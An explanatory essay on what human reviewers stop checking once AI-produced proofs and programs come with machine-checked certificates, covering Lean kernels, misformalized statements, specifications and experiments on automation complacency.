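# What human reviewers stop checking once AI outputs carry machine-verified certificates

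## What a machine-checked certificate establishes and what it leaves to people

A machine-checked certificate is a formal proof that accompanies a mathematical result, a program or a chip design. A computer can check the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting whoever produced it. People have made such certificates for decades, slowly and mostly by hand. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) dates the certificate for the four colour theorem to 2005 and the one for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing to 2014. AI systems now write them in large numbers. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% came with some code for the proof-checking software Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

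This changes the job of human reviewers, such as referees of papers and engineers who approve changes to programs. The machine does one part of the checking far more thoroughly than a person would. People are still responsible for the rest, and it is an open question whether they keep doing it once the machine reports that its check has passed.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that checks proofs written as code. Definitions and statements are written as code too. Users usually build on existing work. In Lean they import Mathlib, a library reviewed by human experts. By Rothgang's count, it holds 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions and has 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept new material. The user then writes any new definitions the work needs, followed by the formal statement (the exact proposition to prove,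 with every definition it uses) and the proof.

Writing out every logical step is tedious, so users call on tactics, small programs that search for steps and fill them in. Tactics can be complicated and can have bugs, and an AI model that writes proofs is even less predictable. This matters little for correctness, because whatever finds the proof has to deliver it in a very plain internal language, and a separate program called the kernel then accepts or rejects it. In Lean, a proposition is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the object's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The guide *What is the kernel?* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that to believe a proof, one needs to trust only the small checker and can ignore possible bugs in the search.

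Because the kernel is small, outsiders can write their own kernels and compare the results. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs independent checkers on all of Mathlib, which is 112 million lines when exported, and the fastest finishes in 63 seconds.

Every proof rests on axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and a command that lists every axiom a given theorem depends on. The command is worth running because it shows whether the theorem relies on `sorry`, which a user can write in place of a missing proof, or on an axiom the user added, which could be false and make anything provable.

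The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class and recommends checking those with a tool named comparator. A person first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and confirms that it proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode it also runs several independently written kernels, a sensible precaution because Lean's own kernel has had a soundness bug, as Buzzard mentions. The result still depends on a short list of assumptions, including that the person who wrote the challenge file wrote the right statement.

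### A false theorem that compiles

Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean of how that can go wrong. The first line imports Mathlib. The second defines a proposition named `FermatsLastTheorem` as `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, which means "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". This looks like Fermat's own statement, and Lean accepts the definition without an error.

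The proposition is false. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* specifies that they start at 0 in Lean. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the condition n ≥ 3 holds but 0³ + 0³ = 0 = 0³, so the proposition fails. It also fails for a = 0 and b = c = 1. Fermat's claim was about positive integers, but the code doesn't include that restriction. Mathlib has its own reviewed version, which rules out only "nontrivial" solutions, those in which none of a, b and c is zero.

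Compiling the definition establishes only that it is a well-formed proposition. The proposition is false, so the kernel will not accept a proof of it, barring a bug or a bad axiom. This particular error does no lasting harm, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will get stuck and find out why.

Making the statement too weak is worse than making it too strong, because an author usually discovers that a statement is too strong when no proof goes through, while a statement that is too weak can still be certified. Suppose an author repairs the statement by adding the condition a·b·c < 0 instead of a·b·c > 0. No natural numbers have a negative product, so the condition never holds and the statement is vacuously true. It has a very short proof, the kernel accepts that proof, the axioms are in order, and the file still carries Fermat's name.

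Fidelity is agreement between the formal statement and what people intended, and a formal statement without it is a misformalization. Buzzard thinks any mathematician competent in Lean would spot the missing zero condition at a glance, which seems right for a formula this short. But a statement includes all its definitions. He points to a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement alone, without a proof, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet have the concepts.

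Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little people may need to check when the Mathlib library already has the right statement. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and uses only the three standard axioms. The paper also reports that a comparator confirmed that the proof's statement matches Mathlib's. To know what the proof establishes, a reader needs to understand Mathlib's statement, which is a few lines long, and the basic definitions it uses.

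### The same gap in compilers and chips

In software and hardware, the formal statement is called a specification. It formally describes what the system must do, and the same gap exists.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code, and it comes with a theorem proved in Rocq. Under the theorem, as stated in the CompCert manual, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behavior matches or improves on a behavior that the source program allows. The manual limits the theorem to the steps after preprocessing and parsing and before assembling and linking, so it doesn't rule out a fault in the linker. The theorem also compares the output with the source program, whatever that program does, so if payroll software rounds every salary down, CompCert guarantees assembly code that does the same.

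The chip example is an arbiter, the circuit that decides which of several components may use a shared resource. *Catching the low hanging fruits on Intel graphics designs* notes that even millions of simulated cycles would not guarantee that an arbiter works, so engineers turn to proof. An exercise sheet from the University of Cambridge (2010) has students check that the arbiter never grants the resource to more than one requester at a time. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this property, but it fails if every request must also eventually succeed. Yet Kailas (2009), in *Formal Verification of Correctness and Performance of Random Priority-based Arbiters*, presents an arbiter that passes this stronger test and still violates its design specification, because the designers cared about the delay between request and grant, and "eventually" puts no limit on delay. Kailas's remedy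 is to prove a property with an explicit bound.

### Five things a reviewer may check

Reviewing covers at least five separate jobs, and a certificate does one of them outright.

| What the reviewer checks | The question | Does a certificate settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inferences | Does each step follow from what came before? | Yes, if the kernel is sound |
| Fidelity | Does the formal statement or specification say what people meant? | No |
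| Assumptions and trusted base | Are the axioms acceptable, and is everything that the proof relies on but does not cover correct? | In part |
| Novelty and significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | No |
| Understanding and reuse | Can people follow the work and build on it? | No |

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for the certificate's claim to hold. For Lean, it includes the kernel and the soundness of Lean's logic; for CompCert, it includes the formal models of C and assembly code. Software can list the axioms, and a second kernel can guard against bugs in the first. But someone who knows C has to judge whether the formal model matches the C that programmers actually write.

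Buzzard told Anthropic that machine-written proofs like the Fermat proof are now robust enough to build on, and the agents did build on one another's theorems. But Anthropic acknowledges in its technical write-up that most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Mathematicians who want to learn from the code have more work to do, although other software can reuse it today.

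### What reviewers checked before certificates

The human check that a certificate replaces may be less thorough than a careful line-by-line reading. For mathematics, the best evidence is *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), a sociologist's study based on 95 interviews, 87 with journal editors, and about 100 technical referee reports. Most papers get one referee. Interviewees said a referee typically spends eight to ten hours on a paper, though some recalled spending 50 hours or even six weeks on one.

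Referees usually look for the main structure of the argument, go to the places where they know from experience the difficulty must lie, and skip what seems plausible, rather than reading line by line. One recalled checking the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then simply believing the second. They slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the write-up suddenly turns vague. They also consider the author's track record. Referees very rarely find a fatal error. Much more often they find a step they cannot follow, and the author can usually fill the gap. The serious errors they miss tend to be found later, when someone (often the author) tries to use the result, and errors in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

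These are editors' and referees' own accounts, and they lean towards higher-ranking journals, so most refereeing is probably less thorough than they describe. The top journals assess significance separately. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* describes how their editors ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's importance and send it for a full check only if the answers are favorable.

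A certificate in mathematics improves on a referee's partial, experience-guided check of the inferences by checking all of them. The time saved is a matter of hours per paper. The referee's reading also served more than one purpose, because a referee who stopped at a theorem that seemed too strong might have found either a broken proof or a misstated theorem.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those were small logic errors, such as a wrong expression in a condition, and only six comments raised a high-level problem. Another 29% of the comments concerned improvements unrelated to correctness,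 such as readability or unused code. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding, and one tester said that understanding the change and the reason for it took most of the reviewing time. This was also the developers' main difficulty, and a proof that the code meets its specification does not explain why the change was wanted.

Reviewers were rubber-stamping work long before certificates existed. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in which 64.7% drew no comments and 18% got little more than "looks good to me". Any claim that certificates cause rubber-stamping has to take these rates as its baseline.

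### Shift and lapse

When an output has a certificate, reviewers can stop checking its inferences. They may then spend the effort they save on checking fidelity, assumptions and relevance (a shift), or they may stop checking those as well (a lapse).

Total reviewing time cannot distinguish a shift from a lapse, since it can fall in both. Suppose a referee used to spend ten hours on a paper, six following the argument and four on everything else (an invented split). The certificate makes the six hours unnecessary. The other four grow in a shift and shrink in a lapse, perhaps to the few minutes it takes to see that the check passed. If they stay at four, the referee has saved six hours and done no harm, which is neither a shift nor a lapse. The relevant measure is time spent on the uncertified tasks, compared with the same kind of reviewer before certificates.

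A shift should produce more comments per paper or per change about definitions, missing conditions, requirements that the specification omits, and whether the result is worth having, while a lapse should produce fewer of these and more bare approvals. Their share of all comments would be misleading, because once comments on inferences disappear, every other kind makes up a larger share even if reviewers write no more of them. Remarks on naming and formatting are not evidence of a shift either, since several of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees described them as what reviewers write to avoid doing a proper review.

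After either a shift or a lapse, nearly all the surviving errors will be errors of fidelity or assumption, because the certificate has removed the rest. Their number and crudeness will differ. After a shift, approved work should contain fewer misformalizations than before, and the remaining ones should be subtle. After a lapse, mistakes as plain as the missing zero condition get through whenever the flawed statement happens to be provable, and they are discovered only when somebody tries to use the result. A crude error in approved work still doesn't prove a lapse, since the reviewer may have read the specification carefully and missed the error. Distinguishing inattention from inability requires evidence of what the reviewer looked at.

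## Arguments about what happens to human review

The argument over whether machine-checked proofs can replace human readers began in the 1970s, when some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this hope rested on a misunderstanding of mathematics. Two of the three renewed their criticism in November 2026, this time of proofs written by AI. Their opponents expect human review to continue, but with a different focus.

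### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to friends, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers then put it in their own words, generalize it and use it in other proofs, and if it holds up, the community comes to accept the theorem. In this account, other mathematicians catch the errors, and formal logic plays little part. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted toward the American answer only when a third group reached it by a different method.

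"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that proofs about programs could never gain trust the way mathematical proofs do, through people reading and checking one another's work. Even for a tiny program, such a proof ran to dozens of pages of shallow steps. Nobody would read someone else's, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all. The paper also calls full automation "out of the question" and predicts that a programmer who fed a real program to an automatic verifier would never see the message "VERIFIED".

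That prediction failed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for the CertiRocq compiler that took about 96 hours with an AI coding agent. A comparable proof took several months by hand. The choice between blind faith and disbelief was also too narrow, since anyone can inspect a small proof-checking kernel and rerun it. Looking back on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, Leslie Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but objects that it contrasted sensible engineering without verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

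Some of those observations still hold. Requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so someone has to translate one into the other informally, and no proof covers that step. By the time he wrote *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the earlier paper, but he still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

The 1979 paper also points out that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, developers adjust either the program or the specification in light of the other until the two match. An AI system that writes both can make them match without any person having said what the program was for.

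The point closest to a lapse in human review is what De Millo and colleagues call the Titanic effect. As people come to feel that a structure is provably right, they remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure, and when the structure does fail, the failure is massive. Their example is Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A human reviewer is also redundancy of this kind, but one decision by language designers is weak evidence about what reviewers do.

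### A proof about a model

The philosopher Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and only experience can show how a physical system behaves. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

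Ten verification researchers wrote a furious reply to Fetzer, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They said he had attacked a parody, since nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware and many technical papers carefully stated the limits of verification. Fetzer answered in the same pages that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised something very like that certainty. Hoare had indeed written that one could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text alone.

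The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), seems right that a correctness theorem is about a mathematical model of the computer, and that confusing the model with the machine is a "Fallacy of Identification". But every use of mathematics in engineering has this gap between model and reality, and engineers manage it by collecting evidence that the model fits. Computers are a fairly easy case because people designed them and know how they work. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), McCarthy granted that machines, manuals and compilers can all be wrong, and added that we would be better off if machine error were the usual cause of failure.

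In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) gives a very short refutation of Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. Ladkin observes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, on any hardware, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but it should worry anyone who relies on the word "verified", because it shows that a program can be verified against a specification that requires nothing.

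Fetzer's argument implies that reviewers still have to check whether the formal model matches the real machine, but it doesn't show that they will neglect to do so. He comes closest in his reply to ten critics, where he warns against pursuing verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Whether engineers actually hold that belief is an empirical question that philosophy can't answer.

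### The case renewed in 2026

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 thesis to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Their attack has three parts: specification, regress and utility.

To illustrate the problem of specification, they use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes or cavities. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubical cavity inside. Mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples to arrive at a proper definition. They warn that an AI model that misreads a boundary condition will flawlessly prove a result about the wrong problem.

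The warning is valid, but the example is poor. Euler's formula is false if the definition of a polyhedron admits picture frames, so a sound kernel would reject every proof of it, as it would for the Fermat statement that failed to exclude zero.

DeMillo and Lipton also say, without giving examples, that mathematicians reading the OpenAI papers must spend days examining the definitions before they can audit a proof. If so, these readers are doing what the optimists hope for, and the complaint is about how long it takes.

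According to the regress argument, whatever checks a proof must itself be checked. Its proponents say that accepting a Lean proof means trusting the AI model that found it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They point to a run of soundness bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and an independent checker missed the error too. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one bad lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it, a danger they call a "Single Point of Collapse".

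Part of this argument is wrong, since the kernel removes the need to trust the model that found a proof. The remaining worry is serious, and the failure of the independent checker matters most, because several kernels give much less protection if their authors make the same mistake. But these faults are in a small number of public programs, and specialists can find and repair them once for everybody, while someone has to read each new theorem to check that it is stated correctly.

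On utility, they grant that the statement and the kernel are perfect and question the use of a proof no one can read. In their view, readers learn only whether the theorem has been verified. Lipton had earlier compared two results on sphere packing. Thomas Hales spent years producing a formal proof for three dimensions. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions was simple enough that several people understood it within days, and within a week she and four others had extended it to 24. This is a good reason to want readable proofs, but verification is still useful without one, because people can rely on a theorem without having read its proof, as users of a verified compiler do every day.

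The paper's economic argument is its most useful part for predicting how reviewers will behave. Proofs now cost almost nothing to produce, but human attention is as scarce as ever, so DeMillo and Lipton expect most of the output to go unread. They invite AI companies to pick one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to defend the definitions in front of an audience.

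Some mathematicians have already declined to read machine-checked proofs. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reports not having read the Lean proof behind an OpenAI preprint on a question in set theory, and not intending to. Karagila doesn't trust the result either, so this isn't a lapse in review, which would mean believing a result without studying it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, takes a position in between. Friedman believes results checked in Lean but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority, and would claim to know the results only after study. Friedman is unusual mainly in being open about believing results without studying them.

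### Where the optimists expect review to go

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the seL4 operating system kernel had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day for each line of code. If AI does most of that work, ordinary software can have proofs too, and Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at AI-written code, as they stopped looking at the machine code that compilers produce. The hard part would then be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

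The comparison with compilers is imperfect. Programmers who ignore machine code still read the source code, which determines nearly everything the program does, while a specification may cover only a few properties. Also, many programmers use the same compiler and report its faults, but each new program needs its own specification, which few people may ever see.

Kleppmann suggests that AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He calls the risk of losing subtleties manageable but gives no evidence. Someone who reads only the English version is relying on one machine translation to check another.

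In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, presented specification as the engineer's central task in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura argues that writing code by hand forced people to think about design, that AI has removed this "beneficial friction", and that having to say precisely what "correct" means would restore it. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests that a person and an AI system write a slow, simple program that is obviously right. The AI system then writes a fast one and proves that the two are equivalent, so the reviewer reads a short ordinary program instead of pages of logic.

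Yet de Moura begins by saying that people stop reviewing carefully once AI code is good enough most of the time, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts every change and no longer reads them. This raises doubt about whether the same people would read specifications carefully. The friction argument answers that doubt only if a person has to write the specification. De Moura also describes a designer stating a property while the AI system makes it precise, which spares the designer most of the friction.

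In de Moura's main example, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original at every compression level. A careful reader would have to notice two limits of this theorem. First, it covers only data smaller than 1024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). That restriction came from the way the AI system built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. The needs of the proof shaped the statement, which is a small instance of the 1979 worry about independence. Second, the theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a "compressor" that copies its input, paired with a decompressor that copies it back, would satisfy it. The converted library also passed zlib's existing tests, which cover behavior that the theorem leaves out.

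In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, thinks the judgments its referees used to make move to two other stages. Before the proof, someone must decide what the formal statement should say, and after it, someone must work out why the theorem is true. He calls the second task an "understanding debt" because only people who understand a method can apply it to new problems.

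Fukui's leading case is the Riemann Hypothesis, whose formal statement experts had written and vetted in Mathlib years before the proof of November 2026. The case shows that experts can review a statement very well, but it isn't evidence of a shift in review, because they did the work long before there was a proof to save anyone time. Fukui limits his claim to famous problems that people can state in an existing library. Most mathematics has no statement agreed in advance, and he thinks a statement chosen by the author of its proof deserves more scrutiny. He adds that the credit system barely rewards people for explaining someone else's proof. He argues convincingly for where review should go, but gives less reason to expect that it will go there.

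### Systems with no specification to read

All three optimists assume that the reviewer has a specification to read. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois disputes this for most software. He says that people know how to verify a large compiler, though doing so would be ruinously expensive, but that nobody could begin to verify a web browser because nobody can say formally what one is. He doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification of a browser.

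According to Dodds, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, its designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating system kernels have specifications like this, and formal verification has succeeded there, but he calls them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Developers elsewhere have manuals, slide decks, accounts of what users want to do, and the existing system, whose behavior becomes the standard because people depend on it. The 1979 paper gave a similar example, the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

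Certificates are still possible for such systems. A proof can establish that a browser never makes a certain kind of memory error, which is very useful. But the certificate covers only that property, and people have to review everything else by the old methods. De Moura's simple reference program helps only where someone can write a program that is obviously right, and an obviously right web browser is not much easier to imagine than a formal specification of one. For most software, then, a shift would mean working out requirements that nobody has written down, which is much harder than reading a page of logic. A reviewer who sees the word "verified" may not realize that this work still has to be done.

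### What reading a proof catches by accident

People read proofs to find bad steps, but they also learn what the theorem says by seeing how each condition is used. If the proof never uses a condition, or solves a famous problem in two lines, they recheck the statement. Anyone who read the very short proof of the Fermat statement with the impossible condition a·b·c < 0 would see the trouble immediately. A certificate removes the usual reason for reading the proof, so this unplanned safeguard is lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

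Mathematicians also become suspicious when a proof they expected to take years takes only a morning. An automated search that stops at the first accepted proof won't flag a surprisingly easy one unless its designers build in that check.

De Moura's side replies that formalizing brings out hidden assumptions better than reading does, and Fukui's case is a good example. He had submitted a paper claiming that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and advised him to formalize it in Lean. His argument required that certain polynomials never take square values, but he had shown only that they weren't squares of other polynomials. The polynomial t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. To formalize the argument, he had to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and then he saw that he had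 no proof of it.

That benefit went to the person doing the formalizing, and someone who receives a finished file from an AI system doesn't get it. Fukui's file is a valid certificate, but of the theorem that no such magic square exists *if* the missing claim holds. A reader who learned only that Lean had accepted the file would think it proved that no such square exists, without that condition.

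If reviewers stop reading proofs, the loss of protection is probably smaller than the argument first suggests. The referees in Greiffenhagen's interviews already skipped much of what they were sent, and nobody was going to read 13 million lines about Fermat. Experts can also find missing conditions without seeing a proof. Friedman recalls explaining a problem to a famous mathematician who, in a single conversation, identified hypotheses that had taken Friedman and an adviser several months to find. So an expert who studies the statement closely may do as well as one who reads the proof. But Friedman attributes that intuition to years of building and questioning mental pictures, and it isn't obvious where the next generation would acquire it.

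Reuse, the other half of the 1979 account, can still expose some errors when machines write the proofs. To apply the faulty Fermat theorem, a later proof would have to supply natural numbers with a negative product, and no such numbers exist. But this protects only theorems that other proofs build on, so a final result, or the specification of a program already in use, may never be tested this way.

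### A model of the errors that remain

A small model shows how much depends on the reviewers. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let q be the share of outputs with an error in the inferences and a the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Let s be the share with an error in the statement and c the share of those that reviewers catch. Then

residual error = q(1 − a) + s(1 − c).

Suppose q = 0.10, a = 0.5, s = 0.05 and c = 0.3. Without a certificate, 5% of outputs still have an inference error and 3.5% still have a statement error, for a total of 8.5%. A certificate removes the inference errors. The right-hand column shows what happens if AI authors misstate things four times as often, with q and a unchanged.

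| Review | s = 0.05 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, c = 0.3 | 8.5% | 19% |
| Certificate, lapse (c = 0) | 5% | 20% |
| Certificate, same attention to statements (c = 0.3) | 3.5% | 14% |
| Certificate, shift (c = 0.8) | 1% | 4% |

A complete lapse in review does net harm when the statement errors that reviewers used to catch, s × c, outnumber the inference errors that they used to miss, q(1 − a). In the right-hand column these are 6% and 5%, so the lapse more than cancels the benefit of the certificate. When statement errors are rare, the total error rate falls even if review stops completely, and an organization could conclude from this that it was right to stop.

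Reading a proof can also expose errors in the statement it proves. If reviewers caught a third of the statement errors they found only because they were reading the proof, then c, the share of statement errors caught, drops from 0.3 to 0.2 when they stop reading proofs, even if they study the statement as before. With a statement error rate of s = 0.05, the residual error rises from 3.5% to 4%.

The model adds the two rates as though no output had both kinds of error, and it counts a typo in a definition the same as a specification that omits the brakes. It has no term for a faulty kernel, for Fetzer's gap between a mathematical model and the physical machine, or for results that are correct but useless. It also treats s as independent of the certificate, although failed proof attempts expose some misstatements before any reviewer sees them.

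Volume may be the most important omission. If the error rate falls from 8.5% to 1% but output grows from 100 to 1,000, the number of errors that get through still rises from 8.5 to 10. If DeMillo and Lipton are right about attention, c won't stay at 0.8 when the same number of reviewers face ten times as many statements.

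## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

The model above uses an invented number for the share of statement errors that reviewers catch. Psychologists have been measuring a similar rate since the early 1990s, mostly with students at simulated cockpits and control panels. Each student works with an automated system that is usually right. The experimenters occasionally make the system fail and count how often the student notices.

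Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. Automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice although other available information contradicts it.

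### Missed failures in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people in a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine missed. In a version where monitoring was the only task, people noticed malfunctions very efficiently regardless of how the routine's reliability varied.

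A proof-checking kernel is about as constant as automation gets, so the first finding suggests that people would stop watching it. The second finding is more reassuring, because a referee reading one certified paper isn't handling other tasks at the same time, though a programmer who approves changes between other jobs comes closer to doing so.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, the psychologist Linda Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their plane passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

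The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, though they needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended the wrong action. Students followed this wrong advice 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter followed it all six times.

These students guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can doubt a system when asked about it and still fail to check it, which is a reason for caution about surveys of how much reviewers trust AI.

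The aid also helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 without it. Students with the aid would have done even better if they had used it as a reminder to check the gauges instead of relying on it.

### What operators look at before they follow advice

Researchers can't tell from a missed failure whether the person looked. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) could tell whether operators had looked because the display hid every reading until the operator clicked on it and hid it again after ten seconds.

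Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was excluded from the analysis, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, identified it and proposed a repair. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The experimenters had warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students had also seen it fail in training, where it missed two of ten faults.

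| | Warning only | Warning and failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

One real failure had a large effect, while a warning alone had little. The failure worked about as well during the test as in training, since the group that received only a warning had nearly caught up by the second missed alarm.

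When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students carried out the repair for it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. On the earlier faults, where the aid was right, these students had checked about half of the relevant readings, while those who caught the error had checked 89%. But about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so a log showing that a reviewer opened the specification is only weak evidence of a review.

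Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias as effects of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and people attend to the manual tasks. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

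That conclusion seems a little too pessimistic, given how much the experience of missed alarms helped. With certificates, though, a sound kernel provides almost no failures to learn from. Reviewers would have to practice on a different kind of failure, a valid proof of the wrong statement. Somebody would have to plant these, because a reviewer who misses one in real work may never find out.

### When checking less is sensible

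The psychologist Neville Moray objected to how his colleagues used the word "complacency". An operator with many instruments has to divide the time among them and should look least often at whatever rarely fails. Even the best schedule will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't show that the operator checked too little. Bahner and colleagues partly address this objection by scoring students against a list of the readings that each diagnosis required. But the list doesn't account for the time or effort a check takes, and after nine correct diagnoses in a row, checking 60% of the readings may be reasonable.

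More recent experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues on people who receive AI advice. People engaged more with the task when the advice was easier to verify or the stakes were higher.

Some invented numbers show what this implies for a certificate. Suppose that an unnoticed error takes 100 hours to clean up later, and that a reviewer who looks for errors catches half of them. If one output in ten contains a bad inference, looking for one saves an average of 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 hours, so a four-hour check is worthwhile. If a kernel has reduced the chance to one in a million, looking saves an average of less than a fifth of a second, so the reviewer should stop looking.

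If one output in twenty has a faulty statement, checking for this saves 2.5 hours on average, and the certificate doesn't change that figure unless it changes how often statements are wrong. A reviewer who uses time sensibly should stop checking the inferences but keep checking the statement, as long as that takes less than 2.5 hours. The defense of reduced checking therefore applies only to the inferences, which the kernel has already checked.

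A reviewer who saves time by skipping a check often isn't harmed by the mistakes they miss. A volunteer referee needs an afternoon to read the definitions in a theorem's statement, but a bad definition harms whoever builds on the theorem three years later. Skipping the statement can therefore make sense for the referee even when it is bad for everyone else.

If that's the problem, making reviewers answer for the result should help, and some evidence suggests it does. In an experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This suggests having a named reviewer vouch for the statement specifically, since a signature on the whole package wouldn't show whether the reviewer had checked the statement.

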